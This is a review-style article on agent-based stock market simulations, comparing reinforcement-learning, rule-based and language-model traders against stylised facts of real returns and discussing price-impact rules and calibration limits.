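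## Is it the learning that matters, or the differences among traders?

The traders in Yao and colleagues' market had different targets as well as trained policies, so either could have made the prices more realistic. *Financial Market as a Self-Organized Ecosystem* (Hashimoto, Takata and colleagues, 2026) compared markets with learning, with differences among traders, and with both. It extends *Emergence from Emergence* (November 2025), which reports the same figures. Learners who differed from one another produced the prices most like real ones. The evidence that the differences matter is fairly good, but the evidence for learning is weaker because the experiment has no market of the same traders without training.

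### Two hundred traders with one policy

The market has one share, an order book and 200 traders. At each of 2,110 steps, the simulator picks a trader at random, who sends an order for up to 20 shares at a price within 5% of the mid-price. All the traders use one neural network, which PPO trains on their combined experience. They can still behave differently, because each trader's observation includes three traits of its own:

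- its risk aversion, from a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.8
- its patience, a discount factor between 0.90 and 0.999 for each later order
- the error in its estimate of the share's fundamental value, typically about 2%

A trader places about ten orders in a simulation. The least patient trader values a reward ten orders away at 35% of its full value, and the most patient trader values it at 99%.

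The traders developed different roles through training, although they were given no rules for acting on these traits. Impatient traders tended to accept poor prices to trade at once. Patient ones asked for better prices and left their orders waiting in the book. Traders with better information earned more.

A trader's behaviour also depended on who else was in the market. When risk aversion was normally distributed, traders' response to volatility changed smoothly from the least to the most risk-averse. When the researchers instead drew risk aversion evenly from the same range, extreme traders became more common, and the population split into buyers and sellers with a sharp boundary between them. They did not report price statistics for this version, so we don't know whether the split made prices more or less realistic.

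### What the reward builds in

The reward for each order is

reward = u − 0.1S − 0.1C − 0.005l − 0.2R

Here u is the trader's utility, a number between −1 and 1 that rises with wealth and falls with risk. S is 1 if the trader has sold shares it does not own, and C is 1 if its cash is below zero. Otherwise they are zero. The last two terms penalise the trader for the state of the whole market. Illiquidity is

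l = 1/b + 1/s + (max(b, s)/min(b, s) − 1)

where b and s are the amounts of waiting buy and sell orders, with more weight on those near the mid-price. The penalty grows when the book is thin or lopsided. If one side has twice as many orders as the other, the part in brackets is 1.

R measures how far and for how long the price has been on one side of the fundamental value. It adds up the gaps since the price last crossed that value, with a weight of 1 on the latest gap, 1/2 on the one before, 1/3 on the one before that, and so on. R is therefore about five times as large for a 1% gap that has lasted 100 steps as for a new 1% gap.

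Hashimoto and colleagues say the reward specifies what to optimise, not how to act. But its penalties push all 200 traders towards a well-stocked order book and a price close to fundamental value, and some of the market's realism may come from that. Real traders, by contrast, don't lose money merely because a share is mispriced, and many profit from it.

The fundamental value may also contribute to the heavy tails. It follows a random walk whose volatility the simulator draws uniformly from between zero and 0.3% per step, apparently once for each simulated day. If the price copied this value, the mixture of calm and volatile days alone would give an excess kurtosis of 3 × (1/5)/(1/3)² − 3, or 2.4. The version with identical traits has the same fundamental value, so the fundamental value can't explain the differences between the two learning markets. It could explain part of their lead over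 the other markets if those used a steadier value.

Total utility fell from 1,017 to 847 when every trader had the same risk aversion, and to 862 when all were equally patient. Equally good information left it almost unchanged at 1,010. The risk aversion result is puzzling because the published formula deducts so little for risk. A trader starts with wealth of about 21,000 on average, including 6,000 in shares, and even if prices moved by 1% per step, the deduction would be only about 0.6. Perhaps the code scales volatility differently from the formula. Otherwise, the trait may work mainly as a label that lets the network assign different roles to different traders. These tests measured utility, so they don't show which trait makes prices realistic.

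### Measuring the distance from Tokyo prices

A pass or fail on a stylised fact does not show how close a simulation came. Hashimoto and Izumi (2025), in *Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations*, proposed using optimal-transport distance instead. It treats each data set as a cloud of points and finds the cheapest way to move one cloud onto the other:

OT = min Σₖ Σₗ Pₖₗ ‖xₖ − yₗ‖²

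The xₖ are simulated points, the yₗ are real ones, and Pₖₗ is the share of the total that moves from xₖ to yₗ. An equal share must leave each simulated point, and an equal share must arrive at each real one. Suppose the simulated returns are 1 and 3 and the real ones are 0 and 4. Moving 1 to 0 and 3 to 4 gives an average squared distance of 1, while the opposite pairing gives 9. The measure takes the smaller value, so the distance is 1. Unlike kurtosis, it compares whole distributions, and a lower value is always better.

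For the learning market, the researchers used three clouds of one-minute data. One contains standardised returns, and another contains the largest absolute returns relative to the point where the tail begins. Each point in the third, which captures volatility clustering, consists of nine absolute returns: one minute's, the next minute's, and those 10, 20 and so on up to 70 minutes later. The researchers chose how widely the traits should vary by minimising a weighted sum of the three distances, with weights of 1, 2 and 4. They tried six settings for each of the three traits and trained a separate market for each of the 216 combinations.

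The real data cover 22 Tokyo shares from January 2015 to December 2021. A simulation has steps instead of minutes, so the researchers used the pace of trading on real days to assign clock times to simulated prices. If 2% of a real day's trades had taken place by 9:01, the price after 2% of the simulated trades became the 9:01 price. The busy and quiet minutes in the simulated data therefore partly reflect when people traded in Tokyo. This can create some correlation between volume and volatility, whatever kind of traders are simulated.

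### Six markets compared

The baselines include zero-intelligence (ZI) traders, who send one-share orders at random prices near the mid-price, and fundamental-chartist-noise traders, who differ from one another but never learn. A third baseline uses an adaptive version of the fundamental-chartist-noise trader, which the researchers attribute to Yagi, Hoshino and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of High-Frequency Trading with an Order Book Imbalance Strategy*. This trader checks whether its fundamentalist and chartist forecasts got the direction of the price right. If a forecast was right, its weight w changes to

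w + 100η|r|(w_max − w)

where r is the actual return, η the learning rate and w_max the largest weight allowed. With η at 0.1, a correct forecast of a 1% move closes a tenth of the gap to the maximum. A wrong forecast loses weight. The trader then rescales both weights so that their total stays the same.

The researchers tested for four stylised facts: positive excess kurtosis, a tail index of about three, a positive correlation between volume and volatility, and a decay coefficient (the exponent β for the autocorrelation of absolute returns) between 0 and 1.

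| Market | Excess kurtosis | Tail index | Decay coefficient | Volume/volatility correlation | Facts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real shares | 7.79 | 2.96 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 4 |
| ZI | 1.19 | 3.79 | None | 0.04 | 2 |
| Rule-based, differing | 6.25 | 3.23 | 1.11 | 0.08 | 2 |
| Adaptive rules, same risk aversion and horizon | 31.38 | 2.56 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Adaptive rules, differing | 10.38 | 2.82 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 4 |
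| RL, same traits | 12.89 | 3.44 | 1.05 | 0.16 | 2 |
| RL, differing | 8.65 | 2.99 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 4 |

Deep reinforcement learning is evidently not needed to pass the four tests, since adaptive traders with a simple rule also pass them all. Their decay coefficient is closer to the real one than the RL market's, but the RL market is closer on the other three statistics and on all three distances. The last column of the table below applies the researchers' own weights.

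| Market | Returns | Tail | Volatility over time | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZI | 0.180 | 0.0100 | 0.34 | 1.56 |
| Rule-based, differing | 0.134 | 0.0091 | 0.30 | 1.35 |
| Adaptive rules, same risk aversion and horizon | 0.234 | 0.0105 | 0.26 | 1.30 |
| Adaptive rules, differing | 0.065 | 0.0048 | 0.26 | 1.11 |
| RL, same traits | 0.140 | 0.0065 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| RL, differing | 0.037 | 0.0032 | 0.10 | 0.44 |

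The RL market's advantage over differing adaptive traders is clearest for volatility over time, where its distance is 0.10 against their 0.26, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04. For returns and the tail, the ranges overlap. The adaptive rules do worse on the volatility distance even though they match the decay coefficient better. This is possible because the coefficient measures only how fast the correlation fades, so a market can match it even if the correlation itself is much too weak or too strong. The distance also reflects the sizes of the absolute returns.

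### Are both ingredients indispensable?

The claim that each ingredient fails alone depends on where the researchers set the cutoffs. A tail index of 2.82 passes and one of 3.23 fails, but every market in the table, including the ZI one, would pass under Cont's range of 2 to 5. Hashimoto and Izumi themselves cite an index of 3.35 for one-minute returns on the German DAX, so a real market could fail this test. The decay test is just as sensitive to the cutoff, with failures at 1.01 and 1.05 and a pass at 0.92. Under Cont's range of 0.2 to 0.4, all the simulated markets would fail, and so would the real Tokyo shares. The kurtosis test also changed between versions of the paper. *Emergence from Emergence* counts 31.38 as a pass and the 2026 version does not, although both state that kurtosis only has to be positive.

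The distances are better evidence, and they favour differences among traders. Varying the traits cut the RL market's total distance from 0.91 to 0.44, and differences helped the adaptive rule-based traders too. However, the researchers chose the RL market with varied traits as the best of 216, while the market with identical traits had only one setting, so some of the gap could come from having more attempts. The traders with identical traits also still started with different amounts of cash and shares.

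The table has only one fairly direct comparison that shows the effect of learning. Among rule-based traders that differ from one another, adaptation reduced the distance from 1.35 to 1.11. The RL family has no market in which the traders differ but are untrained. Adding one could change the conclusion, because Yao and colleagues' untrained networks already produced heavy tails.

"Learning" also means different things in the two families. The adaptive rule-based traders change their weights during the simulated day. The RL network updates only after a trader has placed 1,024 orders, which takes about 97 simulations, so its policy is effectively fixed within a day. The realism of the RL market therefore can't come from traders adapting to the day's events. It might in Yao and colleagues' market, where frozen policies gave much less realistic kurtosis than policies still in training.

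Hashimoto and colleagues scored the models on the same three distances they had used to calibrate them. The 2026 version states that they randomly assigned eleven shares to calibration and eleven others to testing. But both groups cover the same seven years, so any market-wide shock affected both. Stylised facts are also, by definition, common to many shares, so a new share from the same market is an easy test. A later period or another exchange would be a harder test.

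The ZI market is again a weak baseline. The researchers searched 288 parameter combinations for the rule-based traders, but they list no parameters that they tuned for the ZI market.

In every simulated market, the correlation between volume and volatility was far below the 0.43 found for real shares. The highest was 0.16. The test counts any positive correlation as a pass, even 0.01. RL traders with identical traits did just as well as those with different traits, so the differences contributed nothing here.

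### Differences without learning

Traders who never learn can match the tail closely. Hashimoto and Izumi built eight markets of fundamentalist and noise traders, one for each combination of three optional additions: very unequal amounts of cash, trend following, and optimism and pessimism that spread from trader to trader. They compared these markets with real data from 18 Tokyo shares.

| Additions | Tail index | Tail distance (× 10⁻⁴) |
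|---|---|---|
| None | 4.03 | 142 |
| Unequal cash | 3.82 | 88 |
| Trend-following | 3.14 | 13 |
| Shared moods | 3.30 | 25 |
| Unequal cash and shared moods | 3.53 | 62 |
| Unequal cash and trend-following | 3.04 | 7.8 |
| Trend-following and shared moods | 3.06 | 9.3 |
| All three | 2.95 | 6.1 |
| Real shares, compared with one another | 2.95 | 8.6 |

Two of the markets were closer to the real shares, on average, than the real shares were to one another, so a distance below 8.6 is about as good as this test can measure. The study of learning traders gives no such benchmark. Its tail distances cannot be compared directly with these, because similar rule-based markets score very differently in the two papers.

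Trend-following made the most difference. Unequal cash, which is purely a difference among traders, lowered the tail index by only 0.21 on its own, but combining it with trend-following had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Hashimoto and Izumi suggest that a rich trader's large order moves the price, and trend-followers treat that move as information and push it further. More variety did not always help, since adding unequal cash to shared moods made the match to real markets worse.

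Earlier order-book models also suggest that trend-following matters. In *The Impact of Heterogeneous Trading Rules on the Limit Order Book* (2007), Chiarella, Iori and Perelló gave traders different risk aversion, time horizons and forecasting weights. Heavy tails, volatility clustering and long memory appeared only when the chartist (trend-following) part of the forecast was active. *A detailed heterogeneous agent model for a single asset financial market* (2016) reports the same for heavy tails and clustering in a market where traders followed simple fixed rules. Changing how often the chartists took their profits changed the shape of the tails. Traders in both models differed from the start, but those differences were not enough unless some traders reacted to past prices.

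The non-learning markets reproduced volatility clustering less well. In Hashimoto and Izumi's data, the autocorrelation of absolute returns at a lag of ten minutes was 0.11 in the real market, 0.08 in the simulated market with all three additions, 0.03 with trend-following alone and zero with none of them. The RL traders in the later study also had their clearest lead on volatility clustering, so learning may do more for it than for heavy tails.

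### The rule that turns orders into prices

The same traders can produce very different returns if the market responds differently to their orders. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), a simple trader fitted to language models' decisions produced returns with an excess kurtosis near zero when price impact was moderate and above seven when it was stronger. Changing the traders can also make little difference. *Adding to the Regulator's Toolbox* (2011) describes an order book like that of Farmer and colleagues, but with market orders placed by a varied group of traders instead of at random. The results were very similar to those of the original zero-intelligence model. However, the limit orders were still random, so the new traders controlled only one side of each trade.

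Many simulators have no order book and use a formula for price impact. The simplest formula makes the price change proportional to the imbalance between buying and selling. *Agent-based models for latent liquidity and concave price impact* (2013) reviews evidence that real impact grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of the volume, so an order four times as large moves the price only about twice as far.

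This choice directly affects the tails. Suppose order imbalances have a tail index of 1.5. With linear impact, returns have the same index. With square-root impact, a return above x requires an imbalance above x², in suitable units, so the tail index doubles to 3, about the value for real shares. A modeller can therefore get a realistic tail by changing the formula without changing the traders. If the imbalances have thinner tails, square-root impact makes the tails of returns too thin. *News and price returns from threshold behaviour and vice-versa* derives a similar result for a market that reacts to news, where square-root impact can remove heavy tails that linear impact would have preserved. In simulations for *Trading Model with Pair Pattern Strategies* (2008), the square-root rule also gave smaller price fluctuations than the linear one, but a stronger tendency to move in one direction.

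*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) simulates a market with square-root price impact, where one large institution, trained by an evolutionary search, trades against 20,000 small investors who follow the five-day trend. The institution learned to buy, push the price up, sell and wait, in cycles of about 222 days. In simplified equations for this market, the cycles sustain themselves with square-root impact but die out with linear impact.

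The study shows that a learner's effect on prices can depend on the impact rule, but it provides little evidence about stylised facts. The comparison with linear impact comes from the equations, which replace the trained network with a fixed formula. The paper's abstract says that linear impact keeps the small investors' market stable, but a later passage says that it makes the market unstable. The only relevant price statistic is the entropy rate, which is 1 when returns are completely unpredictable. The learner lowered it from 0.988 to 0.972. Such a drop could come from volatility clustering, which is realistic, or from unrealistic predictability in the direction of returns.

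*Decomposing Financial Market Dynamics via Mechanism Analysis in an Evolutionary Multi-Agent Simulation* varies both the population and the price rule in one simulator. Each of its 120 traders has 16 numbers that describe its biases, strategy and limits on risk. One selection method kept the best trader of each type instead of the best overall. This made the strategies much more varied but did not significantly improve realism.

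Switching on a feedback between prices and orders raised the average share of the five stylised-fact tests passed from 51% to 64% in a scenario with random fundamentals, from 20% to 40% in one based on the 2008 crisis, and from 26% to 46% in one based on the 2015 boom. The gain with random fundamentals was not statistically significant on the study's main test. The study classes the feedback as part of the market's mechanics, but it also changes how traders behave, because it sets off a wave of herding when enough biased or heavily indebted traders lean the same way.

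## Do traders run by language models change the answer?

Researchers now build traders from large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text. Simulated markets with these traders pass some stylised-fact tests, but similar markets without them do too. The evidence does not yet show that a language model makes prices more realistic than a simple trading rule does.

### How a language model trades

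A language-model trader is trained before the simulation starts and its network then stays fixed, whereas an RL trader improves its policy through reward. The researcher writes a prompt that describes the trader's character, its cash and shares, recent prices and perhaps the news, and the model replies with an order. The trader can still adapt, because each new prompt includes what has happened since the last one. If yesterday's losses appear in today's prompt, the same network may give a more cautious answer. Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning, but the reward usually has nothing to do with trading, and the simulation doesn't reinforce profitable orders.

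*TwinMarket* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates the Chinese share market with 100 traders run by OpenAI's GPT-4o. It bases the traders' written personalities, including habits such as selling winning shares too early, on the records of 639 real investors. Each day a trader reads news and forum posts, looks up more information, revises a written statement of its beliefs and decides what to trade. The next day's prompt includes that statement as the trader's memory.

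This design lets researchers disturb the market by changing the news that traders read. When Yang and colleagues replaced real news with alarming rumours, the ratio of sell to buy orders rose from 0.50 to 1.00 and prices fell sharply. An RL trader that observes only prices and orders couldn't react to a rumour until somebody had traded on it.

### Four facts from five months of trading

The simulation covers ten share indices from June to November 2023, and the researchers report four stylised facts. Returns had heavy tails, even though the simulated exchange, like the real one, limits daily price moves to 10%. The researchers also found volatility clustering using a GARCH model. Their other two tests differ from those on Cont's list. For the leverage effect, they cite a weak autocorrelation of negative returns, whereas Cont's fact relates returns to later volatility. They also relate trading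 volume to returns rather than to the size of returns.

Their evidence for volatility clustering is that the two GARCH parameters, a₁ and b₁, add up to nearly 1. That sum measures how slowly bursts of volatility fade, not how large they are. If a₁ is 0.09 and b₁ is 0.90, squared returns have an autocorrelation of 0.35 at the first lag, but if a₁ is 0.01 and b₁ is 0.98, which gives the same sum, the autocorrelation is only 0.015. Five months also contain only about 100 trading days, so any autocorrelation for a single index has a margin of error of ±0.2. Having ten indices helps less than it seems to, because the same traders and news move all of them.

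Yang and colleagues say they reproduced the stylised facts without any rule-based techniques. But their prompts assign each trader to fundamental or technical analysis and guide it through the steps, and the technical traders typically follow trends. In Hashimoto and Izumi's markets, trend-following by fixed rules was enough to bring the tail index close to the real one. Without a rule-based market on the same exchange for comparison, we can't tell whether GPT-4o added anything to the strategies in its prompts.

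In a larger run with 1,000 traders, the simulated index had a correlation of 0.77 with the real one. This is less impressive than it looks because the traders read real news from the same months. GPT-4o's training data may also have covered some of those months.

### One trader, thin tails or heavy ones

In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Igor Itkin reduces the TwinMarket trader to a formula. He asked GPT-4o and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek for trading decisions, telling them only the recent price trend, what other traders were doing and their own profit or loss. He then fitted a simple trader to their answers. It followed trends, copied other traders and sold to lock in profits, as real investors do, but its returns had heavy tails only when price impact was strong.

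Suppose a 1% rise leads traders to buy enough to push the price up by another g%, which leads to more buying, and so on. If g is 0.5, the further rises are 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and add up to 1%. As long as g is constant and below 1, normally distributed news gives normally distributed returns, because each return is a weighted sum of past news. Doubling the price impact raises g from 0.5 to 1, so the further rises no longer shrink. They continue until the traders' response levels off or they run out of money, so small pieces of news can occasionally cause very large moves.

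The feedback g is the traders' response to a price change multiplied by the price impact of their orders. If traders ignored past prices and one another, g would be zero however strong the impact was, so their behaviour matters. But Itkin had to choose the impact himself, because the models' answers contain no information about it. Heavy tails in a market of language-model traders therefore depend as much on the price mechanism as on the traders. However, Itkin's trader lacks the original's written beliefs and forum posts, which might have produced heavy tails at moderate impact.

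### A few language models among a thousand traders

In *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) ran the same market with and without language models. They began with 1,000 fundamental-chartist-noise traders and replaced up to five of them with a hybrid called the FCLAgent. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, decides whether the hybrid buys or sells. Conventional rules set the price and size of its order, because the researchers don't trust language models with arithmetic. The hybrids place larger orders than the other traders so that five of them can have a visible effect.

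The researchers compared one-minute returns with those of 18 Tokyo shares.

| Market | Excess kurtosis | Autocorrelation of absolute returns, 1 minute | The same, 10 minutes | Volume/volatility correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real shares | 7.85 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| No language models | 5.11 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| One | 5.21 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Three | 6.54 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Five | 5.87 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

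The researchers count every market in the table as passing, including the one without language models. The hybrids didn't fix that market's two clearest failures, which are that volatility clustering almost vanishes within ten minutes and that the link between volume and volatility is far too weak.

The hybrids may add an anomaly outside Cont's list, the tendency of real shares to do worse after trading near their all-time high. In the Tokyo data, a share 10% below its record gained about 0.7 percentage points more over the next ten days than one at its record. In the simulated market, the difference was almost zero without language models and 1.3 points with five of them. But the latter figure varied so much between the five runs that its 95% interval is −1.1 to 3.7 points, and the difference didn't grow steadily with the number of hybrids.

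The traders' decisions are better evidence. In one run, the hybrids bought and sold about equally often overall, but when the price was at a new record they sold 291 times and bought 102 times. However, the prompt includes the all-time high, and the formula for the rule-based traders doesn't. A rule-based trader that tended to sell near the record might produce the same anomaly, but the study doesn't test one.

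### Rules against prompts

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions*, compared entire populations of language-model traders with rule-based ones. They rebuilt two existing designs, TwinMarket and the simpler StockAgent, using Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They also introduced a hybrid, in which the model scores the news once for each type of investor and a formula turns the scores into each trader's orders. All the simulations covered 50 Chinese shares over the first 117 trading days of 2025.

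The table shows how far each market's daily index returns were from the real ones, in percentage points. The last column gives the average distance the simulated returns would have to shift to match the real distribution.

| Traders | Error in standard deviation | Distance between distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Rule-based | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| StockAgent | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| TwinMarket | 0.97 | 0.59 |

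The rule-based traders came slightly closer to real returns than either design in which a language model writes the orders. All the errors in the first column are large, since the daily returns of a broad share index usually have a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The comparison is also loose, because the rule-based market had twice as many traders as the two prompted ones and ran on separate software. Cao and colleagues disclose that they chose these measures, and which hybrid runs to report, after seeing the results. This could make the hybrid look better than it is, but they had no obvious reason to favour rules over prompts.

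The language-model markets followed the real index better from day to day, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.26, compared with −0.09 for rule-based traders. But these markets included an institutional trader that could read the next day's news, and they received weekly feedback from real prices.

In a separate run of the hybrid, absolute returns had an autocorrelation of 0.17 at a lag of one day, close to the 0.15 in real data. But with 117 days of data, the margin of error is ±0.18, so neither figure can be told apart from zero, and the match isn't evidence that the hybrid reproduces volatility clustering.

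### Do they behave like people?

The usual argument for language-model traders is that they have absorbed human habits from human writing. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a classic laboratory experiment in which participants trade an asset whose fundamental value they know. Groups of people are known for producing bubbles and crashes in this experiment even though they know this value. The language models, all released by early 2025, mostly kept the price near the fundamental value and showed only a weak tendency towards bubbles. Their strategies also varied less than people's do.

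TwinMarket's traders, by contrast, produced a bubble, in which optimism and prices rose together and then collapsed. Their prompts give them biases such as overconfidence, and they read one another's posts. So the human-like behaviour may come from what the researchers wrote into the prompts, much as some of an RL trader's behaviour comes from the reward its designer chose.

Prompts are an unreliable way to control behaviour, though. Cao and colleagues gave their StockAgent and TwinMarket traders five descriptions, from very tolerant of risk to very averse to it, and left everything else the same. More cautious traders should place smaller orders. In five of the six combinations of design and investor type, at least one step towards caution made the average order larger. StockAgent's value investors, for example, went from 0.26% of their wealth to 2.10% between the two most cautious descriptions.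 In the hybrid, a formula sets the order size as a share of wealth:

order = w tanh(μ/γ)

Here μ is the expected return, γ is the caution parameter and w is a cap on the order. With w at 0.6 and μ at 0.05, raising γ from 0.04 to 0.12 cuts the order from 51% of wealth to 24%. The hybrid passed the test for all three investor types, which is unsurprising because its formula makes orders shrink as γ rises.

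*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* tests whether traders act on the tendencies described in their prompts. Its 32 traders decided every ten days of 2024 whether to switch between fundamental and technical analysis. Each of four tendencies was included in the prompts of half the traders. The models were GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen-2.5-72B.

| Tendency | Expected behaviour | Models that showed it |
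|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Keeps its style after worse results | All four |
| Herding | Joins the more popular style | Qwen only |
| Sensitivity to relative wealth | Moves to the style that has earned more | GPT-4o-mini only |
| Sensitivity to mispricing | Turns to fundamentals when prices look wrong | None |

The result for loss aversion is solid, with p-values of 0.004 or lower. The two isolated passes both have a p-value of 0.04, and chance alone would produce an average of 0.6 such results across the twelve tests for the other three tendencies. The benchmark is financial theory, not the records of real investors, so it is unsurprising that a rule-based model whose rules came from the same theories passed all four tests.

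### Realistic prices and human behaviour can come apart

Itkin's simplified trader has three recognisably human habits, yet its market has almost normally distributed returns when price impact is moderate. Conversely, perfectly rational traders who kept the price at its fundamental value would produce heavy tails if that value moved in jumps. The behavioural-consistency study can't show how behaviour affects prices, because its traders buy and sell at historical prices that their orders don't affect. A match with Cont's facts is therefore weak evidence that language models trade like people, and human-like decisions don't guarantee realistic prices.

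Most of these results come from models that their developers have since replaced, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen-2.5. Several were small and cheap even when new. More capable models might trade even more rationally than those Henning and colleagues tested, but they might also herd more.

Another experiment in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* gives a reason to expect more herding. It measured how readily models joined the majority when shown a list of other participants' opinions. As the list grew longer, GPT-4o became less sensitive to a slight majority, and the fitted results imply that groups of more than about 900 would no longer reach a consensus. Its sensitivity stopped declining when the prompt gave it the totals. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 counted the opinions correctly at every length tested, so the fitted results imply no limit on group size for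 them. In the imitation model of Alfi and colleagues, the stylised facts disappear when there are too many traders. A market of newer language models might therefore keep its bursts of herding at sizes where a GPT-4o market would be calm, but the experiment concerned opinions rather than trades.

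## What does passing the stylised-facts test prove?

Researchers often treat a match with the stylised facts as sufficient grounds for running policy experiments on a simulated market. Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues (2017) describe the usual procedure in *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance*. The modeller picks some facts to explain, builds a model and checks that its output shows them, then changes a rule or a parameter to see what happens.

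Using the stylised-facts test to justify a model's predictions about a new rule relies on two inferences. The first is that if simulated prices look real, the model must contain the mechanism that shapes real prices. The second is that a model with the right mechanism will respond to the rule as a real market would. The match alone does not support either inference. Fagiolo and colleagues call stylised facts "unconditional" objects because they describe a whole price series without identifying its cause. For example, an excess kurtosis of 8 is not enough to work out how a tax on trading would affect prices.

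### Many mechanisms, the same facts

Volatility clustering appears in models that have almost nothing else in common.

| Model | Why volatility clusters |
|---|---|
| Maslov | Old orders stay in the book |
| Ghoulmie | Traders slowly switch roles at random |
| Alfi and colleagues | Traders imitate one another |
| LeBaron | Traders with different memories learn about risk |
| Katahira and colleagues | A few players become rich and place huge orders |
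| GARCH | A formula makes today's volatility depend on yesterday's |

All six can pass a test for volatility clustering, so passing can't show which of them resembles a real market. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (Ishbulatov, 2026) calls this problem equifinality and treats a match as only weak evidence for a model's mechanism. Price impact is another possible explanation for a match, since the same simulated trader can produce nearly normal or heavy-tailed returns depending on the impact the modeller chooses.

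GARCH is the most awkward entry because it contains no traders at all. Malmsten and Teräsvirta (2010), in *Stylized Facts of Financial Time Series and Three Popular Models of Volatility*, give formulas for its statistics. If the random noise is normally distributed, the excess kurtosis is

K = 6a₁² / [1 − (a₁ + b₁)² − 2a₁²]

where a₁ is the weight on yesterday's squared return and b₁ the weight on yesterday's variance. (The formula holds only while the denominator is positive.) With a₁ at 0.191 and b₁ at 0.759, excess kurtosis is about 9 and squared returns have an autocorrelation of 0.40 at the first lag. The returns themselves are uncorrelated, their large moves come in bursts, and they approach a normal distribution over longer intervals. Heavier-tailed noise adds conditional heavy tails. That makes six of Cont's eleven facts from one equation and a random number generator.

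If the series is short, GARCH might even be indistinguishable from a real market in how slowly its autocorrelation decays. Malmsten and Teräsvirta split the daily returns of the S&P 500 from 1928 to 2001 into twenty series of 980 days. The autocorrelation of absolute returns faded much faster in these than in the full series, and roughly exponentially, as it does in GARCH. Some of the difference may come from the method, because subtracting each short series' own average hides slow changes in volatility. But many simulation studies use series of about that length.

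Matching the stylised facts also shows little about the mix of strategies in a market. In *Decomposing Financial Market Dynamics via Mechanism Analysis in an Evolutionary Multi-Agent Simulation*, selection changed that mix without improving realism.

### Why the number of passes can mislead

The stylised facts also overlap. In the GARCH formula with normal noise, excess kurtosis and volatility clustering both appear if a₁ is positive and neither appears if it is zero, so passing both tests is really one success. Similarly, runs of calm and turbulent days were enough to produce five facts in the earlier two-volatility example.

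Suppose a wrong model has a 50% chance of passing each of four tests. If the tests are independent, it has a one in sixteen chance of passing them all. If all four depend on the same property, the chance is still 50%, so four passes are no better evidence than one.

Many of the tests are also too easy. Excess kurtosis ranged from 1.19 to 31.38 across Hashimoto and colleagues' simulated markets, so all of them would pass a test that requires only a positive value. Tests of a sign or a general shape often have little power, meaning little chance of catching a wrong model. Fagiolo and colleagues cite a scale of empirical validity on which qualitative agreement of this kind is level 1 and quantitative agreement is level 2.

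Authors also choose which facts to report. Pruna, Polukarov and Jennings (2016), in *A new structural stochastic volatility model of asset pricing*, present a market of chartists and fundamentalists as the only one reported to match such a rich set of facts. The set includes six facts from Cont's list, but they had fitted the model to four of them: the absence of autocorrelation, heavy tails, volatility clustering and slow decay. Only aggregational Gaussianity and the link between volume and volatility were new tests. The set omits the leverage effect and gain/loss asymmetry, and a reader can't tell whether the model failed to match them or nobody tested them. If a wrong model had an even chance of matching each of Cont's eleven facts, it would match five or six on average, enough to make a list of successes look convincing.

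A perfect score would also be suspicious, because real prices don't always show all eleven facts. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues found only seven in single Dow shares when they measured returns per trade. A flawless simulation of one of those shares would therefore fail four tests and score lower than the speculation game of Katahira and colleagues, which passes ten. If modellers add a leverage effect strong enough to see in one share's minute-by-minute prices, they make the simulation less realistic. The proper target is a real series of the same kind and length, measured in the same way.

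### Can prices reveal what the traders do?

If a model contains the right mechanism, researchers should be able to estimate its parameters from real prices. Platt and Gebbie (2016), in *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?*, tried this with an order-book model by Preis and co-authors. It has 250 liquidity providers, who place limit orders, and 250 liquidity takers, who send market orders. Every order is for one unit. The model has six free parameters:

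- **Order rates.** At each step, a fraction α of the providers and a fraction μ of the takers send an order.
- **Cancellation.** Each waiting order disappears with probability δ.
- **Buying pressure.** The takers' probability of buying, q, moves in steps of size Δ and tends to return to one half.
- **Placement depth.** Providers place orders at a random distance from the best price on the other side, with an average of about λ = λ₀(1 + C|q − ½|/s), where s is the typical size of q − ½.

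The depth rule links the two groups. When most takers are buying, or most are selling, providers place their orders further from the current price, which leaves fewer orders near it.

Platt and Gebbie calibrated the model to one week of one-minute Johannesburg share prices for the mining company Anglo American from November 2013. They used the method of simulated moments, in which a search program adjusts the parameters until statistics of the simulated prices come close to those of the real prices. The statistics were the mean, standard deviation, kurtosis and Hurst exponent of the log price, plus a measure of the distance between the simulated and real distributions. They ran the search twenty times from random starting points.

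The searches ended with similarly good fits but different parameters. Platt and Gebbie then ran a second search method eight times on the two depth parameters alone and eight times on the other four alone. The table gives the standard deviation between searches as a share of the mean, calculated from their standard errors.

| Parameter | All six fitted together | Fitted in two groups |
|---|---|---|
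| Basic depth, λ₀ | 35% | 1% |
| Response of depth to buying pressure, C | 68% | 2% |
| Limit order rate, α | 51% | 29% |
| Market order rate, μ | 40% | 25% |
| Cancellation probability, δ | 36% | 22% |
| Step in buying probability, Δ | 76% | 51% |

With all six parameters free, the calibration narrowed them down very little. The estimates of α had a standard deviation of 0.10, hardly less than the 0.12 for values drawn uniformly from its starting range of 0.1 to 0.5. When the others were fixed, the two depth parameters settled on clear values, but the remaining four still did not.

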